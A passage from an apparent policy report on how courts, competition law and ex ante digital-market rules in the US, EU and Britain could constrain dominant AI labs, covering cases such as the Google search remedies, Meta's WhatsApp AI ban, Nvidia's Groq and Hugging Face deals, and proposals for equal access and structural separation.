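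Claimants may also lack standing to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because a claimant generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. A user who sued to make the government act against a lab for concealing test results would probably lack standing for the same reason.

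Legislators can make neglect easier to review by giving regulators specific duties. For example, if a law required an agency to open an investigation within 30 days of an incident report and the agency missed the deadline, a court could order it to start the investigation but could not tell it what to conclude.

British courts are more willing to examine a decision not to prosecute, but they too defer when officials cite national security. In 2006 the director of the Serious Fraud Office stopped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, a British defence company. Saudi representatives had threatened to end cooperation against terrorism if the investigation continued. Campaigners won in the High Court, but in *Corner House* (2008) the House of Lords ruled that the director could lawfully consider the danger to British lives. Although that threat came from a foreign state,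 courts could use the same reasoning to uphold a regulator's decision to give in to a lab whose models the country's defences needed.

### Fines in Brussels and private regulators in London

EU judges have more control over fines than over most other decisions. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Its lower court, the General Court, hears such cases first. In 2022, the General Court upheld most of the Commission's decision against Google over its Android phone software, but recalculated the fine, reducing it from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

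EU judges can annul other Commission decisions, such as an order to restrict a model, but cannot replace them with their own. They still examine the evidence closely. In *KME v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice held that judges may not rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid a full review of the facts and the law.

This review protects labs well but can take a long time. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for excluding a rival chipmaker. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, then annulled it in 2022 after the Court of Justice ordered it to reconsider. The Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024, 15 years after the fine, which is longer than large language models have existed. Under American state AI laws, the attorney general has to persuade a judge before a lab pays any penalty. This avoids part of the problem but may delay punishment for a clear violation.

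Third parties have fewer rights than the fined company. A customer or rival can challenge a Commission decision addressed to a lab only if it affects them directly and in a way that sets them apart from others. The EU courts held in *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) that a private company cannot make the Commission sue a member state for breaking EU law. A competitor of a state-owned lab could therefore complain to the Commission about favouritism but could not force it to sue the state.

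Under an unusual British rule, courts can review private bodies that do a government's work. The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers enforced a code of conduct for company takeovers in London, although no statute or contract gave it that power. In *Datafin* (1987), a bidder complained that the panel had wrongly cleared a rival. The Court of Appeal held that it could review the panel because the panel performed a public function and the government relied on it as part of its system of regulation. The bidder still lost because the panel had made no legal error.

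A private organisation that approved AI models with the government's support might be reviewable for the same reason. A powerful lab would not be reviewable just because many people depended on it. In the *Aga Khan* case (1993), the Court of Appeal refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of a racehorse, although the club controlled British racing. The club's authority came from agreements with owners and trainers, and it was not part of a system of government regulation. A lab that suspends a user under its terms of service is in much the same position.

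American courts are even more reluctant to treat a private body as the state. In *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private company running public-access television channels, even though New York City had chosen it for the job. The Court reasoned that governments had not traditionally been the only ones to run such channels, and the same is true of testing AI models.

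### The abuses courts can reach

Courts are most useful against state misuse when the government punishes a lab, because the lab knows what happened, has suffered an obvious loss and can afford good lawyers. Now that the president can dismiss most regulators at will, a court may also be the only federal body able to resist him. But this protection depends on the lab having owners who are separate from the government and want to fight it in court. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have replaced its directors and removed the restrictions on Claude, and no one at the company would have sued.

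Citizens have much less protection when the government uses a lab against them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. People whose conversations with an AI assistant reached an intelligence agency would face the same problem unless someone leaked the evidence or prosecutors used it in court.

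Courts mostly cannot address neglect and concealment through judicial review, because the lab's own conduct is private and *Heckler* protects a regulator that ignores that conduct. Injured people can sue the lab for damages, but only after the harm has happened. Market abuse also requires a different kind of case, under competition law. Judicial review applies there only when a company challenges a competition authority's decision.

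Abuse of leverage is the hardest kind for courts to address. A lab's refusal to renew a government contract is a private decision, and a court can enforce only the terms the lab has already accepted. A court may also hesitate to act against a lab that the public depends on. In a 2012 case that Lin cites, a federal appeals court found a legal error in an environmental agency's decision but let the decision stand because canceling it could have caused blackouts. A judge might similarly find that a regulator had unlawfully approved a dominant lab's model but leave the approval in place because hospitals could not work without the model.

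## Competition law after the fact: abuse of dominance and mergers

Competition law governs a lab's own commercial conduct, which is mostly outside the scope of judicial review. A competition authority can act against a dominant lab for excluding rivals, usually years after the exclusion began, and can block a merger that would reduce competition.

### What an authority must prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, makes it an offence to monopolise a market. Under *Grinnell*, the claimant must prove both monopoly power and conduct that excluded rivals. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit set out steps for deciding whether conduct is exclusionary. The claimant must first show that the conduct harmed competition as a whole, not just a single competitor. The firm can then offer a legitimate business reason. If it does, the claimant must refute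 that reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

A firm can also break section 2 by attempting to monopolise a market. The claimant must prove exclusionary conduct, an intention to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. A lab could therefore be liable while its market share was still too small for an American court to call it a monopolist.

Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, the European Commission must prove that a firm is dominant, that it abused its position and that the abuse may affect trade between member states. Conduct can be an abuse if it departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding rivals, even if no rival has left the market yet. The firm can defend its conduct with an objective justification, such as security.

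Article 102 also forbids a dominant firm from exploiting its customers, for example by charging a price that bears no reasonable relation to the product's value. American law has no such rule, so a company that gained its monopoly lawfully may charge what it likes. A dominant lab that tripled its prices might break European law, though authorities rarely bring such cases because they are reluctant to decide what a fair price is.

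### Four ways to exclude a competitor

Suppose a lab dominates the market for paid access to frontier models and also sells a coding assistant. Other companies build competing assistants on its model.

| What the lab does | American law | European law |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a competitor access to the model | Nearly always lawful | Unlawful if the competitor cannot do without it, and sometimes in other cases if the lab built the service for outsiders |
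| Sells the model only with another product | Unlawful if the products are separate and the tie harms competition | Similar |
| Signs exclusive cloud or distribution deals | Unlawful if they close off a large part of the market | Unlawful if they are capable of excluding competitors and the lab cannot justify them |
| Slows service to customers that compete with it | Usually treated as a partial refusal | Can be an abuse, but is hard to prove |

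Labs already deny competitors access to their models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Anthropic had strong competitors, so it was free to choose its customers. A dominant lab in the United States would have almost the same freedom.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell the other owner lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor.

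The Court made that exception very narrow in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon ran New York's local telephone network, and a federal statute required it to let competitors use it. A law firm that was a customer of one competitor, AT&T, alleged that Verizon had filled its rivals' orders slowly to discourage customers from switching. The Court dismissed the antitrust claim. It reasoned that forcing a monopolist to share what it has built could discourage investment, would require judges to set prices and terms, and might help competitors to collude. It also placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its competitors voluntarily, and telephone regulators had already penalised it for the delays.

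Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships, explains that a claimant must now show that a monopolist gave up profitable business and could only have meant to harm competitors. A lab could often escape liability under this test. Suppose a lab earns $6 million a year from supplying a competitor's coding assistant. It stops, and users who switch to its own assistant bring in $8 million. The lab is immediately $2 million better off, so it has not sacrificed any profit.

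A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch. Microsoft had withdrawn access to a Windows 95 feature that Novell wanted to use for WordPerfect, a competitor to Word. The court considered Microsoft's profits as a whole, so gains on Word could make up for losses on Windows. In 2021 a judge likewise threw out the Federal Trade Commission's complaint about Facebook's general policy of denying competing apps access to its interface. That policy closely resembles a lab's refusal to sell API access to competitors.

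European law gives competitors more help. The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery service. Refusing access is an abuse only if the competitor cannot do without it, the refusal would eliminate all competition from that competitor, and there is no objective justification. A coding company that could switch to another frontier model would fail this test. In *Android Auto* (2025), Google had kept an app for finding charging stations off its car-display platform. But the EU's Court of Justice held that the app's maker did not have to show that access was indispensable, because Google had designed the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. Most labs sell API access to outside developers, so a European authority could try the same argument against a dominant lab.

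Tying is easier to attack in the United States. A court asks whether the firm has power over one product and uses it to make customers take a separate one. Software companies can often reply that the two products work better together, and in *Microsoft* the D.C. Circuit declined to treat such ties as automatically illegal. A lab that built web search into its assistant could use this defence, but the defence would be much weaker if the lab sold API access only to companies that also rented its cloud servers.

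Judges reviewing an exclusive deal examine how much of the market it closes off and for how long. Contracts between AI developers and phone makers can affect many users. For example, Apple has agreed to base future Siri features on Google's Gemini models, and it reports more than 2.5 billion active devices, according to The National Law Review. The deal would raise a serious antitrust question if Google dominated the market for models and the contract kept competing models off Apple's phones.

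Slow service is the hardest of the four to detect, because labs ration computing power every day and a customer whose requests take longer cannot tell whether the cause is congestion or sabotage. An investigator would need the lab's own records of how it allocated capacity. European authorities can treat degraded service as an abuse. An American claimant would face the same obstacles as a competitor that a lab had cut off completely, because the alleged abuse in *Trinko* was also slow service. Jing identifies a similar risk for the labs themselves. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, agreed in April to supply Anthropic with computing power in a deal that Jing values at $45 billion. There is no evidence that SpaceX has slowed Anthropic's service, but Anthropic may behave more cautiously toward a competitor that could do so.

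### The Google search case

The government's case over Google's search engine is the best recent test of how quickly American law can restrain a dominant technology company. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches and paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Many of the contracts also barred them from preinstalling a competitor. After a nine-week trial in late 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained its monopoly unlawfully. He announced remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the complaint, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*.

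OpenAI released ChatGPT two years into the case. By the remedies stage, Mehta considered AI chatbots a serious threat to traditional search engines and wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots. Google objected that the case had never been about AI. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta replied that a remedy could cover AI to keep Google's illegal conduct from affecting the new market.

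Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, or require phone makers to install Gemini to get a licence for Google's other apps. It may pay for Gemini to stay on a device, but only for a year at a time, and its partners must be free to offer competing assistants. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with "qualified competitors", which can include AI developers such as OpenAI. Qualified competitors must protect the data, pose no risk to national security and show every year that they still intend to compete.

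Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. He feared that a ban on payments would hurt the companies that receive them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* that a group of academics, advocates and competitors called the remedies he ordered "relatively modest" and argued that Google could still dominate both search and AI.

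In his opinion, Mehta quoted a warning from *Trinko* that judges should not force a company to deal with others unless they can justify the duty and oversee it properly. He could still order Google to share data as a remedy, because its exclusive contracts had already broken the law. The warning has nevertheless proved sensible. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had shared no data because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta was still worried about delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The remedies last only six years (Mondaq, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*), so a slow start could greatly reduce their value to competitors.

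Both sides want the D.C. Circuit to change the result. Google argues that it won customers with a better product, and that AI companies should in any case receive no data because their products "did not even exist" during the period the case covered. The Justice Department and the states defend the ruling but ask the court to consider a ban on default payments. Without a ban, the states argue, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court is due to hear the appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

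It will also hear the Federal Trade Commission's appeal in its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The commission sued in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, largely because the judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube. The market had changed during the case, and this is even more likely to happen in AI, where a lab could release several generations of models between a complaint and a judgment.

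### The AI investigations of 2026

European authorities acted much faster over Meta's decision to bar competing AI assistants from WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. In February the European Commission sent Meta formal objections, saying it was probably dominant in consumer messaging and had abused its position by refusing access, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for rivals to stay in business.

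On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, and faces fines of up to 10 per cent of annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission can issue such an interim order before it finishes its case, but it needs evidence that a violation is likely and that waiting would cause serious, irreparable harm to competition.

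Meta argues that competitors don't need WhatsApp because people can find AI assistants in app stores and on websites. This is a reasonable point about ChatGPT, but less so about smaller services such as Luzia, which had been available in WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected the argument in its full decision, which it published in October. The Commission also rejected Meta's claim that technical strain justified the ban. Italy's competition authority had opened its own case in July 2025 and in December of that year ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, before they took effect.

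Britain's competition authority, the CMA, is examining Microsoft's business software, including its Copilot assistant, though not as an abuse case. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft the "strategic market status" that Google and Apple have. If it does, it will investigate whether other AI providers have a fair chance to compete with Copilot. Microsoft replied that customers can already use competing services with its products, and a final decision is due by February 2027, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

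The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. Cherney, Dastin and Godoy reported in October 2026 that officials had asked whether Nvidia gave customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and the processors it gained through a deal with Groq, a smaller chip designer. If it did, this could be unlawful tying. Officials have also asked whether Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important channel for distributing AI models. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers. The department has not sued, and the reports rely on unnamed sources.

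In each of these cases, the company's power comes from an older market (messaging, office software or chips). None of the authorities has accused a lab of dominating the market for frontier models, so how an authority would prove such dominance is still untested.

### Mergers and the deals that escape review

Merger control lets an authority stop a deal before the companies combine. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the government of most deals worth more than about $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The government must persuade a judge to block a deal. The European Commission can block a merger itself, but the companies can challenge its decision in court.

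These rules work well when one company buys the whole of another, but AI developers often get money, technology and staff in other ways. An American investor does not have to notify a purchase of up to 10 per cent of a company's voting shares if it has no plans to influence the business. In a partnership or limited liability company, an investor generally has to notify only if it gains a right to at least half the profits or, on dissolution, half the assets. EU merger control covers only deals that give lasting control. Hiring a company's engineers is not normally an acquisition, and neither is a non-exclusive licence, since the owner can still use the technology and license it to others.

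| Companies | Form of the deal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion for a minority stake, with cloud commitments | US study but no lawsuit; the CMA found in 2025 that Microsoft had not gained control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $8 billion for a minority stake, with cloud commitments | US study but no lawsuit; the CMA found in 2024 that Anthropic's British business was too small to review |
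| Microsoft and Inflection | Licence, and jobs for most of the staff | US inquiry but no lawsuit; the CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it in 2024 |
| Nvidia and Groq | Non-exclusive licence, and jobs for most of the engineers | US investigation still open |

According to Jing, the Federal Trade Commission found that Microsoft and Amazon had in effect tied their investments in AI labs to the labs' promises to spend money on the investor's cloud services. A smaller cloud company could offer better service or a lower price and still lose the labs' business because it didn't have billions to invest. These ties can weaken, though. OpenAI threatened an antitrust complaint over Microsoft's terms and later signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

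Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) describes a difficulty for regulators. The companies that can afford to finance a lab are often the ones the lab might displace, so they have reason to limit its growth. But if the government had barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the money on its own models, and OpenAI would have been a weaker competitor to Google. This is a good argument against banning such investments, though not against reviewing their terms. A regulator could, for example, let Microsoft keep its shares but forbid an exclusive cloud contract.

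The Groq deal is harder to defend as help for a competitor. In December 2025 Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip designs and hired its chief executive and most of its engineers. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives price estimates ranging from $17 billion to $20 billion. The companies did not submit the deal for review. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reports that Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, which still runs a cloud service, but that two Democratic senators said the deal appeared designed to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

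The Justice Department began investigating shortly afterwards. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* says the department may fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day. Over a year that is about $19 million, or 0.1 per cent of a $20 billion deal, which would hardly deter companies from failing to notify.

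American authorities can challenge an acquisition years later, even if the companies did not have to report it. The chemical company du Pont bought 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake was unlawful because it gave du Pont an advantage in selling paint and fabrics to the carmaker. The same law could apply to a cloud company's stake in an AI lab. But a court can order an investor to sell its shares much more easily than it can return engineers to their old employer.

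The European Commission may lack the power to review the purchase of Hugging Face. It normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in annual EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). A member state with the power to review smaller deals can refer one to the Commission, as Italy did when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli software company. The Commission cleared that purchase, but Nvidia challenged its right to review it, and EU judges are due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review the purchase of Hugging Face.

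### Abuses that competition law does not reach

A lab that hides a dangerous test result may harm the public without excluding any competitor. Safety regulators and consumer protection law can address this, but competition law generally cannot. European competition authorities have slightly more scope to act. In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominance by combining users' data without valid consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when it assesses an abuse. An authority might try the same with a breach of the AI Act, but it would still have to connect the breach to the lab's dominance, and nobody has tested this approach.

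Competition law also does little about political misuse. A lab that slanted its assistant's answers in favour of one candidate would not exclude another lab by doing so. If a lab persuaded Congress to pass a licensing law that only it could satisfy, the harm to competition could be severe, but the lobbying would be lawful. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek government action, even if they want it to hurt competitors. If a dominant lab cut off a ministry during a political dispute, the ministry might have a claim in Europe, where a dominant supplier needs a good reason to stop serving an established customer. In the United States, the ministry would have to rely on its contract.

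Winning by skill is not an offence either. Google's appeal rests on the principle that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government can accept that principle and still argue that Google won partly through exclusive contracts. A lab that pulled far ahead through better research would have signed no such contracts. *Trinko* would also protect its decision to keep its best model to itself. Competition law could stop the lab from buying its remaining rivals or shutting them out of phones and cloud services, but it could not make the lab give up its lead.

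### Enforcement as political leverage

Antitrust cases can take years, and officials have wide discretion over whether to bring them. A president who controls the enforcers could therefore use an investigation to extract favours from a lab. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers have always worked for the president, so this risk predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. In a 1971 White House recording, President Nixon told an aide that threatening the television networks with antitrust suits might be more useful than filing them. The department sued the networks the following year.

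Recent cases also show signs of political pressure. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let the advertising company Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic, on the condition that it would not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics. The commission said this would prevent collusion among advertisers, but the condition also addressed a long-standing complaint of the president's supporters. That month the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks shortly before trial. It then dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them said that well-connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement, which the department denied.

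Nvidia may be especially exposed to this kind of pressure, or especially well protected from it. The Hugging Face deal has to pass review by the Trump administration, and Trump has taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a diplomatic trip to China and awarded him the National Medal of Science. Trump has also disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock. Asked by Reuters about its investigation, the Justice Department said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence". But Cherney and colleagues found no indication that Trump was involved.

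The Google case is the best evidence against the worry. The first Trump administration filed it, the Biden administration took it to trial, and the second Trump administration won the remedies, with 49 states on its side. *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department was still asking for tougher remedies in July 2026. An independent judge decided every important question. State attorneys general and injured companies can also bring their own antitrust suits, so dropping a federal case would not fully protect a lab the president favours.

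These safeguards work better once a case is in court. A 1974 law, passed after a scandal over Nixon's intervention in another antitrust case, requires a judge to check that a settlement serves the public interest. It does not apply if officials quietly close an investigation or keep one open for years. Under the Google judgment, officials will also have a say in whether an AI developer is too great a national security risk to receive search data. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 during a dispute over contract terms, so a lab that had quarrelled with the government could reasonably fear losing access. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the Justice Department to publish its reasons when it closes a major investigation, and by letting a court review any decision to deny a company the data.

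## Rules set in advance: access, separation and utility regulation

Ex ante rules place duties on a designated firm in advance, without proof of wrongdoing, and so avoid the long delays of competition cases. The European Union and Britain have adopted such rules for digital companies since 2022. Regulators of railways, telephones and electricity have used stricter versions for more than a century. Three of their tools could apply to a dominant lab: requiring equal treatment of customers, separating its businesses and controlling its prices.

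### Gatekeepers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach customers. A company can become a gatekeeper only through a service in one of ten categories, which include search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. The company must also have a significant impact on the EU's market and an entrenched and durable position, and the service must be an important gateway between businesses and users.

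The European Commission can presume all this if a company meets certain numerical thresholds. The company needs annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. AI assistants grow so quickly that, under the three-year condition, one can be very large for two years before the presumption applies to it. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, and about 120 million for the next six months.

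The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds, after a market investigation. It is trying this with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that cloud services can appear to have few users because their buyers are usually institutions. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November that the Commission was set to designate both, but the Commission had announced no decision by early December. The outcome matters to labs that sell mainly to businesses through an API, because their user counts could be misleadingly low for the same reason.

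Companies may also argue that their users have alternatives. TikTok's owner did, but in October an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument, saying that TikTok could be an important gateway even though its users also used other social networks, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. If the judges agree, a lab could not escape designation just by showing that its customers also pay for a competitor's model.

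A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. It may not rank its own products above competitors' or use business customers' private data to compete with them. It must also let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeating an offence. After three breaches in eight years, the Commission can temporarily ban acquisitions and, if necessary, order the gatekeeper to sell part of its business.

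By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission found that small browsers had gained users and that more than 40 companies had built products on the new rights to move data. But it was assessing its own work, and Kirkwood notes that many app developers still faced technical and contractual barriers. The speed of enforcement is better evidence. The Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024, the month the duties took effect, and fined Apple and Meta 13 months later, while the American case against Google's search engine took nearly five years to produce a remedy.

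Some of the most important DMA decisions for AI concern Google's older services. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android phones as its own assistant, Gemini. Computertrends' *EU nařizuje Googlu otevřít Android konkurenčním AI asistentům a sdílet vyhledávací data* lists 11 functions, including starting an assistant by voice and letting it act inside other apps, and says that users must have them by August 2027. A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI services that search the web, from January 2027. Google has appealed against both decisions and asked for interim relief, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission also fined Google €890 million over its search results and app store, about 0.25 per cent of its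 parent company's annual revenue.

### Strategic market status in Britain

The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" under a 2024 Act. It must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a strategically significant position there, as ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026) explains. The CMA can base the second finding on the company's size, the number of businesses that rely on it or its ability to extend its power into other activities. The company must also have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or British turnover above £1 billion. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead, which suits AI better than the EU's presumption based on the past three years.

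Under the British regime, the CMA writes requirements for each company, rather than applying a standard list of duties, to promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It can also make broader "pro-competition interventions", which may include separating a business. A designation lasts five years, and the maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025 after finding that it handled more than 90 per cent of British searches, a figure that counts AI queries answered with search results. The designation covers Google's AI summaries and AI search mode but not the Gemini assistant, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026). In June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features.

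A further proposal shows how hard it is to keep search and assistants apart. In September the CMA proposed that Google offer Android and Chrome users a choice of search services each year, which could include AI assistants. In its consultation response, Google argued that including assistants would be unlawful because the CMA had excluded them from the original designation, and that well-known assistants could crowd out the smaller search engines the rule was meant to help. The second objection is more plausible than the first, which may be overstated because offering ChatGPT as an alternative to Google's search does not place duties on ChatGPT or Gemini.

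### Which AI services the rules cover

| Service | EU gatekeeper rules in early December 2026 | British rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI search features | Apply where the feature is part of Google Search | Apply |
| Gemini assistant | No separate designation, but Google must open Android to its competitors | No designation |
| ChatGPT | No designation | No designation |
| Microsoft's Copilot | No designation | The CMA has proposed designating Microsoft's business software, including Copilot |
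| Models sold through an API | No designation | No designation |

OpenAI does have duties for ChatGPT under another European law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, minors and public security. The Act does not require OpenAI to treat competitors fairly.

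The Commission could still make an assistant a gatekeeper service. Its *DMA Review* said it would assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were giving the Commission their user numbers. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. An assistant that books flights through another company's app seems to fit this definition, but a model that a lab sells only through an API probably does not, because the lab's customers build the service the public uses.

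The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market research group, notes that the Act cannot apply to a new AI company outside the listed categories, however large it becomes. Even a designated assistant would not have to offer businesses access on fair and equal terms, one of the Act's most useful duties, because that duty covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission decided in April not to add generative AI as a separate category. The Act's existing rules may stop Google from using Android to favour Gemini, but they would do little about a lab whose power came from the model itself.

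### Equal treatment of customers

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose a rule for AI models themselves that would bar labs from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A lab could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow that customer's service or use the customer's data to copy its product. Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, and Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017.

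They note that nine in ten companies in a 2025 class at the start-up incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and that nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell applications themselves. When Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that OpenAI might buy. The proposed rule would not have allowed Anthropic to cut access for that reason.

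Since 1934, American telephone law has forbidden only discrimination that is "unjust or unreasonable", so a company can charge less for business that costs less to serve. Under a similar rule, a lab could give large customers a discount and suspend a customer that was building malware.

The harder cases involve prices. In a hypothetical example, a coding assistant needs $15 of model access per user each month at the lab's public price, plus $8 of other costs. The lab sells its own assistant for $20. A competitor that matches this price loses $3 per user, while the lab makes $7 because running the model costs it only $5. Both assistants formally face the same access price, so a simple ban on discrimination might miss the problem. A regulator could instead test whether the lab would cover its assistant's costs if it paid the public price for access. In this example it would not, so the lab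 would have to charge less for access or more for the assistant. American antitrust law offers competitors little help. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected claims over such a squeeze by a company that had no antitrust duty to supply its competitors.

Wheeler's experience shows that such rules need a firm basis in statute. In 2015 his commission required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The next administration repealed the rule in 2017, the one after that restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. The court relied on *Loper Bright*, which had ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous laws. If an agency tried to regulate AI models under telephone law, the courts would probably strike down those rules too.

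Ramzanali and Wheeler would apply their rule now, although no authority has found any of the three labs dominant. The case for acting now is debatable while customers who lose access to one model can switch to another. It would be much stronger if only one frontier lab remained, but requiring equal treatment would not stop that lab from overcharging all its customers.

### Separating models from applications and cloud

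Structural separation removes a lab's conflict of interest by preventing it from owning applications, so the regulator no longer has to detect each act of favouritism towards them. The United States tried this with railways in 1906, when Congress barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Railways that owned coal mines had been able to give their own coal better treatment than their competitors'.

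*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman, applies this tradition to AI. It divides the industry into layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and finds several of them highly concentrated. Separation would keep a company that dominates one layer out of the next. Their shorter brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warns that monopoly in these layers can threaten national security and resilience as well as harm customers.

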